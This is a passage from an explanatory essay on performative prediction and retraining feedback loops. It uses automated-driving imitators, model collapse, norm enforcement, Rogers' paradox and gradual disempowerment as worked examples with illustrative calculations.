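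To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% rise in human drivers' airbag crashes, such an experiment would need about 6,300 of these crashes in each of two groups of cities. At the crash rate in Waymo's benchmark, that would take 3.9 billion miles of driving per group, about 14 times what Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026. Differences between cities would raise the mileage needed, although records from before the lottery would help correct for them. But human drivers would drive these miles anyway, and the police already record many of their crashes.

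Changes in behavior should show up long before changes in crashes. Roadside cameras could measure how closely people follow, how often they cut in and how long pedestrians wait before stepping out. The measurements would have to continue long after each change in the share of automated vehicles, since people need many encounters to learn that these vehicles always stop, and may be slow to unlearn it if a company makes its cars drive more assertively.

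## Retraining on a population that already contains the model

Once automated cars are on the road, new traffic recordings include their driving. If human drivers copy the shorter gaps these cars keep, the recordings include that change too. When developers retrain on this data, later versions of an imitator learn partly from earlier versions and partly from people who have adapted to them. The theory of error growth described earlier assumes the policy stays fixed while errors spread through the population. Retraining adds a slower feedback loop, in which each version of the policy helps produce the training data for the next.

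### Predictions that change what they predict

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could reliably forecast the economy, because people would act on a published forecast and so change the outcome. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the reply that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in 1954. If the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will come true even after people have reacted to it. Suppose 60% of drivers take a bridge when 0% are forecast to take it, and this share falls steadily to 20% as the forecast rises to 100%. Then a forecast of about 43% comes true.

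Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into machine learning. They write $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on a record $z$, repeated retraining means

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Each new model is the best fit to the data its predecessor produced. A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the smallest loss on its own data, $\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$, of all deployable models.

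Perdomo and colleagues show the difference between a stable model and an optimal one with a biased coin. A feature $x$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and the model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12+\theta x$. The true probability is $\tfrac12+\mu x+\varepsilon\theta x$, so a change in the prediction changes the true probability by $\varepsilon$ times as much. Let $\mu=\varepsilon=0.2$ and $x=+1$. The stable model has $\theta=\mu/(1-\varepsilon)=0.25$. It predicts heads 75% of the time, and the coin comes up heads 75% of the time. The optimal model has $\theta=\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)=1/3$. It predicts 83%, although the true figure is only 77%. Its average squared error is still slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188), because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

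Neither definition mentions harm. If imitators tailgate and the people around them have learned to do the same, the policy can be stable because it matches the traffic it has produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data they generate never contradict them. An optimal model could be worse, because making people more predictable would improve its score even if they also crashed more. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) finds that a model can shape its own data and still make predictions that are practically indistinguishable from the outcomes, but that such predictions are often undesirable.

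### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{M}.$$

Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon M/\gamma$. (Here $\varepsilon$ is no longer the cloning error.)

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is how far the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. For imitators, it depends on their share of traffic. If one car in a thousand is an imitator, a new version barely changes the driving records unless people react strongly to it. As that share grows, more of the records come from the imitators' own driving.

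The curvature $\gamma$ measures how steeply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best fit. The average loss is almost flat in situations that the records seldom cover, such as near-accidents, so the data barely constrain the policy there. The smoothness constant $M$ limits how much a changed record can alter the direction in which training pushes the model. If $M$ is large, small changes in the records can change the next version a lot.

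For a model that predicts one number and is trained on squared error, $\gamma$ and $M$ are equal, so the condition becomes $\varepsilon<1$, meaning the data have to move less than the model did.

If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. A navigation app that predicts whether a shortcut will be jammed can illustrate one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples. If the app puts the chance of a jam below one half, everyone takes the shortcut and it jams. Otherwise nobody takes it, and it stays clear. If the app is retrained every night on that day's traffic, it alternates forever between predicting a jam and predicting a clear road. No prediction is stable, because the outcome jumps from jammed to clear when the prediction reaches one half, instead of changing continuously with it.

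Under similar conditions, Perdomo and colleagues also show that every stable model lies within a distance proportional to $\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every optimal one. When imitators make up a small share of the population, stable and optimal models are nearly the same, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that in general a stable model can be far from optimal. The theorem doesn't cover most driving policies, because neural networks do not have losses that curve upward everywhere. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later work that relaxes this requirement by measuring sensitivity in terms of predictions instead of parameters.

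### A weak signal can outlast strong feedback

Perdomo and colleagues' condition covers only weak feedback. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when the model's influence is strong. In the simplest version, the average outcome in situation $x$ is

$$s(x)+\beta f_t(x).$$

Here $s(x)$ is a stable signal, meaning a part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, $f_t(x)$ is the deployed model's prediction, and $\beta$ is the strength of the feedback. A model trained on squared error learns the average outcome, so

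$$f_{t+1}=s+\beta f_t .$$

If $\beta$ is between $-1$ and $1$, each round multiplies the remaining error by $\beta$, and the model settles at $s/(1-\beta)$. If $\beta=1$ and the signal is nonzero, no stable model exists.

Hardt's main result is that even much stronger feedback need not drown out the signal. Adding a penalty $\delta f(x)^2$ on large predictions, a standard technique called regularization, changes the update to

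$$f_{t+1}=\frac{s+\beta f_t}{1+\delta}.$$

This converges whenever $|\beta|<1+\delta$, so a large enough penalty ensures convergence however strong the feedback is. It converges to $s/(1+\delta-\beta)$, which has the wrong size but the right proportions between situations.

Another method is normalization, which rescales the model to a fixed size after every round. Suppose a video site's clicks depend 90% on its own ranking and 10% on the quality of the videos. Hardt measures error as the angle between the model's predictions and the signal, which here is quality, and proves that the tangent of half this angle falls by at least a tenth each round. After 22 rounds, it is at most about a tenth of its starting value. The site therefore ends up ranking videos by quality, despite quality's small influence on each round of clicks.

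Hardt stresses that only the ranking survives, not the absolute numbers. A ranking is enough for a video site, but a car has to stay a particular number of seconds behind the car ahead.

### A time gap that shrinks with each version

This example uses invented numbers to show how the share of imitators affects the gap between cars. Without imitators on the road, human drivers keep a gap of 1.8 seconds. With imitators present, people move 30% of the way from 1.8 seconds toward the imitators' gap. In each round, the developer retrains the imitators on the average gap of all cars. A small training bias, perhaps from a sensor that slightly misreads distances, makes the imitators' new gap 0.05 seconds shorter than that average.

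If the imitators' gap is $g_t$ and their share is $p$, then

$$g_{t+1}=p\,g_t+(1-p)\big[1.8+0.3\,(g_t-1.8)\big]-0.05 .$$

The feedback is $\beta=p+0.3(1-p)$, where $p$ comes from the imitators' own driving and $0.3(1-p)$ from the people who adapt to it. Subtracting 1.8 from both sides gives

$$g_{t+1}-1.8=\beta\,(g_t-1.8)-0.05,$$

so the gap settles at $1.8-0.05/(1-\beta)$.

| Share of imitators | Feedback β | Imitators' final gap | Human drivers' final gap | Rounds to complete 90% of the fall |
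|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.335 | 1.72 s | 1.78 s | 3 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 1.66 s | 1.76 s | 6 |
| 90% | 0.93 | 1.09 s | 1.59 s | 32 |
| 95% | 0.965 | 0.37 s | 1.37 s | 65 |
| 100% | 1 | none | no human drivers | never settles |

At a 5% share, the gap nearly settles after three rounds, having shrunk by less than a tenth of a second. At 100%, it shrinks by 0.05 seconds every round and reaches zero after 36 rounds. Above about 96%, the formula gives a negative final gap, so the cars would collide before the gap could settle. A developer who saw only the result at 5% might reasonably conclude that retraining is harmless.

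The usual test compares an imitator with the traffic it learned from, and it would miss this error because every version's average gap is within 0.05 seconds of that traffic's, at every share and in every round. The error shows up only when the imitator is compared with the original human drivers, or in its effects. Shorter gaps made lines of cars with ordinary adaptive cruise control (ACC) amplify disturbances, and imitators with similar responses would probably do the same.

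The model simplifies human behavior. People would probably adapt less to imitators they rarely meet, which would lower $\beta$ at small shares and make an early trial look even safer. The share of imitators also varies from road to road. If the policy can learn a separate gap for each road, it might keep 1.72 seconds where imitators are rare and 1.09 seconds where they make up 90% of the traffic.

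### Why Hardt's theorem does not prevent this

The shrinking gap is consistent with Hardt's result that retraining finds the stable signal, because that result assumes an unbiased fit. The signal here is the part of the average gap that comes from people's own preference, $s=1.26(1-p)$ seconds. With an unbiased fit, retraining would settle at $s/(1-\beta)$, which is exactly 1.8 seconds at any share below 100%.

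With the bias, retraining behaves as if the signal were $s-0.05$. It cannot separate a persistent preference from a persistent mistake, and it magnifies both by $1/(1-\beta)$. The bias is small compared with the 1.2-second signal at a 5% share, but at 90% the signal is only 0.126 seconds and the bias is still 0.05.

When the cars make up 100% of traffic, the data contains no signal from human drivers. Without bias, any gap would be performatively stable, whether 1.8 seconds or 0.2, because the cars would be matching only each other. Even the smallest bias makes the gap drift with each retraining.

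Hardt's remedies need care here, because a penalty on large predictions pulls the gap toward zero. At a 90% share, with no bias and $\delta=0.1$, the gap would settle at 0.74 seconds. Hardt gives a formula for recovering the correct value, in this case by multiplying by about 2.4, but the developer would have to apply the correction before putting the policy on the road.

Penalizing distance from the original human gap would be safer. Suppose training minimizes the squared distance from the current average plus $\delta$ times the squared distance from 1.8 seconds, and the bias still shortens the gap by 0.05 seconds. With every car an imitator and $\delta=0.25$, the gap settles at 1.55 seconds. The penalty gives training a stable reference that the traffic no longer contains. Anchored self-play works similarly, because its reference clone comes from a fixed sample of human driving. An anchor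 also holds back improvements, so developers would need to check occasionally that the old human gap is still the right one.

### Model collapse

Language models face the same loop, because the text they produce ends up on the internet and in later training sets. Researchers fear this could lead to model collapse, in which each generation of models loses some of what the original data contained, starting with what was rare.

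In Hardt's idealized version, a model learns the exact distribution of its training data. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the data comes from the previous model and the rest is fresh human text with distribution $P^*$, then

$$P_{t+1}-P^*=\lambda\,(P_t-P^*).$$

The error after $t$ rounds is $\lambda^t$ times the original error, where $\lambda$ is the fraction of the text that is synthetic. Even with 90% synthetic text, the error falls to about a tenth of its original size in 22 rounds. At $\lambda=1$ the model doesn't change, so it neither improves nor collapses.

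The fresh fraction can also shrink over time, but not too quickly. If it starts at one half and halves each round, 29% of the original error never goes away.

Rare behavior can disappear because real models learn from finite samples. Suppose human drivers make a particular emergency maneuver in one of every 10,000 situations. The first imitator learns from 10,000 situations recorded from human drivers, and each later one learns from 10,000 recorded from its predecessor. There is a 37% chance that the first sample doesn't include the maneuver. Once a sample lacks it, imitators that learn only from their predecessors never perform it again. After ten rounds, the chance that the maneuver has vanished is 84%. Average driving would have changed very little, and an ordinary test would probably not include a situation that calls for the maneuver.

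Researchers disagree about how likely model collapse is in practice. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues warned that models degenerate when they train on generated data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that developers usually keep their old data, and that adding synthetic data to the original data prevents collapse. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call it a "hypothetical scenario".

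When every car in the time-gap example is an imitator, the gap depends heavily on which data the developer keeps. If each version trains only on the latest traffic, the cars keep no gap at all after 36 rounds. If the developer keeps the original human records and adds an equal amount of new data each round, the gap after 36 rounds is still 1.59 seconds, because each new error makes up a smaller share of the growing pool. The gap keeps shrinking, but it would take hundreds of millions of rounds to lose a full second.

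Keeping the old data helps even more if the training errors are random instead of all in one direction. If new data replaces the old, random errors add up, and after 100 rounds the typical deviation is ten times that of a single round, whereas if the old data is kept, the typical deviation never exceeds about 1.3 times that of a single round.

However, a growing pool also preserves the mistakes it started with. Hardt finds that the error then shrinks as a power of the number of rounds, not exponentially. Suppose a tenth of each round's new data is human, and the initial pool is the size of one round's data. After 22 rounds, a developer who keeps everything still has 76% of the original error, compared with 10% for one who uses only the latest mixture. Accumulation therefore makes most sense when the original records are good and the developer can still tell which records came from people.

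### Several companies retraining at once

So far one developer has controlled all the imitators. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, consider several learners whose models affect one another's data, such as banks that lend to the same applicants. If one bank tightens its rules, the people it rejects apply to the others. Zhang and colleagues' results require

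$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\frac{M_i\,\varepsilon_i}{\gamma}\right)^2<1,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is how strongly learner $i$'s data respond to all $m$ models together. For $m$ identical learners, each one's ratio has to stay below $1/\sqrt m$.

Splitting a fleet among more companies doesn't necessarily make it less stable. If the companies in the time-gap example have equal shares and all train on the average gap of all traffic, each company's influence shrinks as their number grows, and the condition for stability reduces to $\beta<1$, as for a single company. The average gap settles at 1.8 seconds minus the companies' average bias divided by $1-\beta$. Competition would therefore help if some companies' biases were positive and others negative, but not if all the companies used sensors with the same fault.

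Learners can also destabilize one another by correcting the same problem at the same time. Suppose one of two parallel roads carries 100 more cars than it should, and a navigation app has learned to redirect the excess. With one app, the roads balance the next day. With two, each unaware of the other, 200 cars switch, and the other road then has 100 too many. With three, the imbalance switches roads and doubles every day until the apps run out of drivers to redirect. Each app would still pass a trial in which it was the only one redirecting cars.

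If each app corrects a fraction $c$ of the imbalance, $m$ apps together multiply the imbalance by $1-mc$ each day, so it dies out only if $mc<2$. In more complicated settings, corrections that are too large can produce chaos, in which tiny differences at the start lead to very different results later. Georgios Piliouras and Fang-Yi Yu proved in 2023 that several learners predicting the same outcome can reach a stable optimum if they update in small enough steps, but may become chaotic if the steps are too large. In a chaotic system, data from previous versions would be a poor guide to how the next version will behave.

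Sharing one model between different populations can have the opposite effect. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* that a model trained across many groups of users converges if a weighted average of the groups' sensitivities is low enough. The model can therefore converge even when some groups are highly sensitive.

The time-gap example works the same way. Say there are ten equally weighted cities, nine with a 5% share of imitators and one with 100%. If the model were trained only on the last city, its gap would shrink without limit, but with training on all ten, the gap settles at 1.72 seconds because the data includes human drivers from the other nine. This protection weakens as imitators spread in those cities too.

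### Outcomes that nobody records

Most of this theory assumes that the developer sees a fair sample of what the model produces. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies cases in which the model's decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. For example, a bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them.

In their main example, which is extreme, all applicants would repay their loans. Nine in ten have a feature $x=-1$ and the rest have $x=+1$. The model's score is $\theta x$, with $\theta$ between 0 and some maximum, and the bank lends to anyone whose score is at least zero. With complete data, the best fit is $\theta=0$, and the bank lends to everyone. But if $\theta$ starts even slightly above zero, the bank lends only to people with $x=+1$. They all repay, so retraining on their loans pushes $\theta$ to its maximum. The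 bank now rejects the other 90% of applicants with great confidence, and it has no repayment records for them that could reveal the mistake. Nobody here changes their behavior in response to the model, so the failure comes entirely from the missing outcomes.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose assuming the worst about the unseen cases, within limits set by similar cases that the lender has seen. In a simulated loan market with 400 rounds of retraining, their method came closer to the solution with complete data than the four other methods they tested. The method requires knowing how quickly the chance of repayment can change between similar applicants, which a lender can't learn from accepted applicants alone. The lender could estimate this by accepting a few applicants at random.

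An imitator's records are missing similar evidence. A car that never merges into short gaps collects no evidence about how other drivers would respond if it did. If a developer trains only on trips that ended without incident, the records also omit cases where the same action led to a crash. A bank can afford a few random loans, but a car cannot safely try random merges, so the missing evidence would have to come from simulation or from human drivers who still merge into short gaps.

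Companies also usually start in a few places and then expand. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask how well a model trained on a sample will work in the whole population if the sample, the population or both react to the model. One of their examples is a routing app tested in San Francisco before its release across the Bay Area. In the worst case, people in the sample behave as the model predicts while everyone else does the opposite of what it predicts. Retraining would then make the model look better in the trial but perform worse outside it.

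Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on the size of this difference and apply them to German records of job seekers, where predictions are used to decide who gets job training. The guarantee weakens as more people get job training because of the predictions. Likewise, if an imitator strongly changes driving in its first city, its developer may learn less there about driving in the next one. But Rodemann and colleagues also find that retraining the model on the altered sample can sometimes strengthen the guarantee.

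### Measurements outside the laboratory

The best field measurements come from online services. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) gave more than 80 people a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and collected about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two cut them by more than half. When the page also showed advertisements or shopping boxes, the loss was 66%.

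Because the arrangement was random, the difference in clicks must come from position, not from the quality of the result. A system retrained on these clicks without correcting for position would partly learn from its own earlier rankings. But the experiment measured only one step of this loop and did not retrain anything.

The total effect also depends on how much of the population the model reaches. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a hypothetical shopping site that gets 80% of its search visitors through Google, with 70% of those arriving when the site ranks first or second. Assuming an effect slightly smaller than the 66% effect, Google could redirect about 30% of the site's search traffic. A search engine with a tenth of Google's reach and the same effect on each user could redirect only 3%.

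Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation*, observed a complete feedback loop in the housing market. The property website Zillow publishes an estimated price, the Zestimate, for individual homes. Fu and colleagues studied changes in Zillow's algorithm that shifted the estimates for reasons unrelated to the homes, and found that both asking and sale prices moved with the estimates. Zillow then quickly updated its estimates for the same homes and for comparable ones, so an error could in principle spread from house to house.

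In the simulations from *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation*, however, disturbances soon faded. Hardt's recursion gives the same pattern when $\beta$ is below 1. But buyers and sellers can still inspect a house and disagree with the estimate. A market where algorithms set most prices would have less of this outside information.

These studies don't show how strong the feedback is in traffic, but a company could estimate it from its own cars. Hardt shows that three successive versions are enough in the simple model, because each change is $\beta$ times the one before. In the time-gap example with a 90% share, the gap goes from 1.800 to 1.750 and then to 1.7035 seconds. The second change is 93% of the first, so $\beta=0.93$. The company could then predict the fall to 1.09 seconds when the gap has shrunk by less than a tenth of a second.

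The measurements would have to be very precise. If the second change were 0.0475 seconds instead of 0.0465, the predicted final gap would be 0.80 seconds instead of 1.09. Averages over many cars might be precise enough, but the estimate also assumes that nothing else changes between versions. The company would have to keep its share of traffic steady through two rounds of retraining, and people would need enough time in each round to get used to the new version.

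## Why a norm can weaken when its followers no longer enforce it

Norms depend on how people respond to violations, and retraining cannot teach an imitator a response that its records never contain. Where two lanes merge, most drivers wait their turn, partly because anyone who drives past the queue can expect others to honk and refuse to let them in. If nobody jumps the queue, a recording of the road shows drivers waiting their turn but not how they respond to queue-jumpers. A car that learned from this recording would also wait its turn, but it might let in every queue-jumper.

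A norm consists of compliance plus the responses that keep others compliant. According to *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri holds that people follow a social norm only if others who matter to them follow it or approve of it. Such a norm is an equilibrium, because each person does best to comply as long as the others comply and would object to a violation. An agent that complies unconditionally fits in perfectly but does nothing to keep others compliant.

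### Eight strategies with the same record

Antony, Wu and Szeto (2011), in *Imitation with incomplete information in 2×2 games*, offer a way to count what the records leave out. Their players meet repeatedly, choose each time whether to cooperate or defect, and remember only the previous round. A strategy therefore specifies an opening move and a reply to each of the four possible outcomes of that round. That makes five choices with two options each, so there are 32 strategies.

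If everyone cooperates, an observer sees only two of the five choices, the opening move and the reply to mutual cooperation. The other three could be anything, so eight strategies leave identical records. Four of them retaliate when a partner defects, including tit-for-tat, which opens by cooperating and then repeats the partner's last move. The other four keep cooperating whatever the partner does. More recordings of the same population would not help distinguish these strategies. Tang and colleagues' regret gap measures this weakness.

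Real records contain some violations, but if they occur in only one encounter in 1,000, a policy that never responds to violations still gets the other 999 right. A few examples of how people respond to violations in one city may also be a poor guide to another. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* points out that societies vary substantially in their informal rules for punishing violations.

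An imitator's behavior in situations it hasn't seen others handle depends on the habits it already has. Antony and colleagues simulated players who copied only the moves they had seen a more successful partner make and otherwise kept their own old choices. Cooperation still prevailed. The most common strategy was grim trigger, which defects after any outcome except mutual cooperation. Former defectors could learn it easily because they only had to copy the cooperative moves and already defected in every other case. A machine trained on cooperative records has no such habit of defecting, and cooperation is the only action it has seen.

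### When defection starts to pay

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much this can matter. In each round, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Robert Axelrod used these payoffs in his computer tournaments. Suppose each encounter lasts ten rounds, and a developer replaces tit-for-tat players with imitators that always cooperate. The table gives each player's total.

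| Player | Against tit-for-tat | Against an imitator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Imitator | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Defector | 14 | 50 | 10 |

Without defectors, every player cooperates in every round and earns 30, whether imitators make up 1% of the population or 99%. A regulator who tracked cooperation would see no change at all. But a lone defector who meets imitators with probability $p$ does better than the residents if

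$$50p+14(1-p)>30,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p>\frac{16}{36}\approx 44\%.$$

Longer encounters help only a little. With five rounds the threshold is about 38%, and it never rises above one half, however many rounds there are.

This example has a problem if the players know which round is last. Defecting only in round ten against tit-for-tat earns 32, and if both players reason backward from there, they defect in every round. Szabó and Fáth explain in *Evolutionary games on graphs* that theory predicts this, although people in experiments often cooperate. A random ending avoids the problem. If each round has a 90% chance of leading to another, encounters last ten rounds on average, and every figure in the table still holds as an average. A population of tit-for-tat players is then an equilibrium.

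The norm also becomes more fragile well before imitators reach 44% of the population. If the developer keeps the imitators' share fixed at $p$ while the people around them choose between tit-for-tat and defection, defection does better than tit-for-tat once defectors make up more than $(16-36p)/17$ of the population. This threshold falls as $p$ rises, so fewer defectors are needed to undermine the norm.

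| Share of imitators | A lone defector earns | Share of defectors needed before defection pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14 | 94% |
| 20% | 21 | 52% |
| 30% | 25 | 31% |
| 40% | 28 | 9% |
| 50% | 32 | none |

If imitators make up 40% of the population, a temporary outbreak of defection in a tenth of the population would be enough to make everyone else defect. If imitators make up half the population and all the people switch to defection, the people get 30 points, the same as when everyone cooperated. The imitators get 15, so whoever they act for bears the whole loss. If imitators make up less than half, the people who switched also end up worse off.

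Evolutionary game theorists have long known about this weakness. Unconditional cooperators earn exactly as much as tit-for-tat players while everyone cooperates, so selection doesn't remove them. Their number can drift upward by chance until defectors can invade the population. Occasional mistakes even favor unconditional cooperators. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident in the first round, they take turns punishing each other and finish with 25 points each, whereas an unconditional cooperator whose tit-for-tat partner makes the same mistake keeps cooperating and finishes with 27.

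This kind of drift depends on luck and is slow in a large population. A company that sells imitators can raise their share much faster, and the 27 points would look like a reason to buy them.

Once a norm has collapsed, people who look only to their own gain may not rebuild it. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated pairs of players who kept adjusting their strategies. When both players accepted only changes that raised their own payoff, about 6% of pairs with random starting strategies ended up cooperating, in a game where cooperating gave the partner twice what the cooperator gave up. Pairs that began by defecting kept defecting. When one player instead tried to raise the pair's total payoff and keep the two payoffs close, most pairs came to cooperate. The simulations covered pairs, not whole populations,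 but they suggest that a machine with a suitable objective could help restore a norm that a plain imitator would have let weaken.

A tester can easily detect this failure by pairing one imitator with one planted defector and comparing the defector's 50 points with the 14 it would get against tit-for-tat. Thinking of all the violations to test is harder, because people often notice a norm only when someone breaks it.

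Having machines enforce norms also has risks. A fleet of self-driving cars with a faulty idea of what counts as a violation would repeat the mistake everywhere, whereas a person who wrongly takes offense spoils only one encounter. We also would not want machines to copy some human responses, such as blocking a queue-jumper with a car.

### Rules that show whether anyone is enforcing

People seldom know how many of those around them would enforce a norm. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) argues that "silly rules" help people find out. A silly rule, such as a dress code, is one that people can break without doing direct material harm to anyone.

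One example comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil whose men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. The men smoke the feathers and keep the arrows warm, which seems to serve no practical purpose. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine of them. One man makes his arrows too long and decorates them with bright feathers. The other men mock him, and he is the only man who keeps apart from the rest.

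An AI system that learned only what makes an arrow fly would drop these customs. A behavior clone would keep them but might never mock anyone for breaking them.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, each interaction involves a potential rule-breaker, a victim and a bystander. Some group members are punishers, who give up a small part of their payoff to signal that they will act against violations. The potential rule-breaker complies if the bystander is a punisher and breaks the rule otherwise. Under an important rule, the victim gains a point from compliance and loses a point from a violation. Leaving aside what punishers give up to signal, members therefore benefit from belonging to the group only if more than half of them are punishers. Members estimate this fraction from the signals they see, and leave for good if their estimate is too low.

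Silly rules give members more evidence about how many others are punishers. Suppose 70% are. After ten interactions under important rules, a member's estimate of that share has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so an unlucky run could easily make the group look unsafe. If nine interactions under silly rules accompany each important one, the member has seen 100 bystanders and the standard error is under 5 points.

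The simulations, with 100 agents in each group, support this. When members became less confident for no good reason, groups with many silly rules that were easy to follow kept more of their members and collapsed less often. When the number of punishers had really fallen too low, these groups collapsed faster, which is an advantage in this model because staying was no longer worthwhile.

But the rules can't use up too many points. When signaling took away 0.02 points per interaction, the groups with the most silly rules soon collapsed, while those with the fewest survived. If 95% of interactions are silly, a punisher loses 0.4 points to signaling for every important interaction, which is a lot when the most anyone can gain from that interaction is 1.

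Imitators could make compliance a misleading sign of how well a group enforces its norms. In the model, members see directly who is willing to punish. In practice, people often have to infer this from how many others comply, which works only if people comply because others would object. Suppose 40% of bystanders are punishers, too few to make the group worthwhile. If half the potential rule-breakers are imitators that always comply, and the rest comply only when the bystander is a punisher, an observer sees 70% compliance and wrongly concludes that the group is well policed. A newcomer who uses compliance to decide whether to trust strangers would be relying on a norm that most people no longer enforce.

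Enforcement is also a skill that agents have to learn. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) trained groups of agents by trial and error in a simulated world where they collect berries. Each berry is worth 4 points, but one type is poisonous, and an agent that eats it starts to get only 1 point per berry 100 steps later. The delay makes it very hard to work out which berry caused the drop.

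Some groups had a taboo on eating the poisonous berry. An agent that ate one appeared to the others in a different color, and any of them could then fire a beam that took 35 points from the offender and earned the shooter 15. A shooter that hit an innocent agent lost 20 points. Other groups had this taboo and a second one on a harmless berry, with the same penalties.

The first taboo helped agents avoid poison without understanding it. The second, a silly one, helped them learn to punish and comply faster and more reliably, and groups that had it did better in the middle stages of learning. Köster and colleagues attribute this to the silly taboo giving agents more violations to practice on. By the same reasoning, newcomers surrounded by imitators that never break a rule would get little practice at enforcing it.

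The simulation makes enforcement easier than usual because it marks every offender and rewards whoever punishes one. In everyday life, someone who objects to a queue-jumper gets no such reward and may end up in an argument. The result is therefore better evidence about how enforcement is learned than about whether people will make the effort to enforce a norm. Researchers have since used invented silly norms to test whether language models can learn a community's rules, as in *Reading the Room* (2026).

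### Copiers need someone to copy

When people find things out for themselves, others can copy what they learn without doing the work themselves. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that this can eliminate the benefit of copying.

Suppose that knowing the right way to do something is worth 1 point, and that working it out costs 0.3. In each generation there is a 10% chance that the world changes and old knowledge becomes useless. Those who learn for themselves always end up with 0.7. A copier pays nothing and imitates a random member of the previous generation, who may be out of date or may have copied someone who was. If copiers make up a fraction $x$ of the population, a copier's chance $q$ of being right is on average

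$$q=0.9\,\big[(1-x)+x\,q\big],\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{0.9\,(1-x)}{1-0.9\,x}.$$

| Share of copiers | A copier earns | Population average |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 74% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.50 |

A trial with a few copiers would succeed, because they would earn 0.90 while people who learn for themselves earn 0.70. But if people switch to whatever earns more, copying spreads until it loses its advantage, when 74% of the population copies. Everyone then earns 0.70, the same as if copying had been impossible, a result known as Rogers' paradox. The average is highest when about half the population copies, but copying still earns more at that point, so people keep switching to it.

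*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds an AI system to a model of this kind. Its 1,000 simulated people could learn for themselves, copy one another or copy the AI, and after each step the AI's knowledge became the average of everybody's. Learning for oneself succeeded about 63% of the time after subtracting the model's penalty for it. The population's score for understanding its world settled at 0.58 without any copying, and at 0.58 again when people could use the AI without penalty. Making the AI more reliable or lowering the penalty for using it, relative to human teachers, did not change this.

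Collins and colleagues then tried several remedies. One made the AI unavailable whenever people could expect to do better on their own. People relied on it much less, but the population's long-run score stayed the same. The researchers compare this to a 1995 result by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, in which some ways of learning helped the individual but not the group.

Magnus Enquist and colleagues proposed a reply in 2007 that worked better. People consult the AI first and investigate for themselves if its answer is wrong. If the AI is right 58% of the time and a person's own efforts succeed 63% of the time, someone who does both is right about 84% of the time. The population's score also rose, though less when the world changed very quickly. This calculation holds only if people can recognize a wrong answer, which is easy when a recipe fails but much harder with medical or legal advice.

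An AI that investigates the world itself could also raise the score if it was usually right and its investigations used few resources. If it was often wrong, people did worse unless they checked its answers. Current AI systems run code and search for evidence, so they are closer to this version than to the one that only averages what people know.

In the last variation, relying on the AI eroded people's own ability. Each time someone learned from the AI, their chance of learning alone fell by a tenth, so seven consultations cut it by more than half. Even when people checked the AI's answers, the population settled at a lower score than it reached without this erosion. It avoided most of the loss if people could also learn from one another, because they gradually relied less on the AI. Withdrawing the AI after the damage also brought the score back up. Real skills might not return so easily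 once the people who could teach them have retired.

### Institutions that need people

States and companies also depend on people, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this is partly why these institutions serve people's interests. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a company needs workers and customers. Voting gives people some control, and so does the possibility that they will strike, leave or refuse an order. If AI takes over the work, institutions could lose this reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power.

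Carvalho (2025) makes a similar economic argument in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. Elites have always needed other people's labor, and if they no longer did, they would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education. Carvalho presents this as unlikely but catastrophic.

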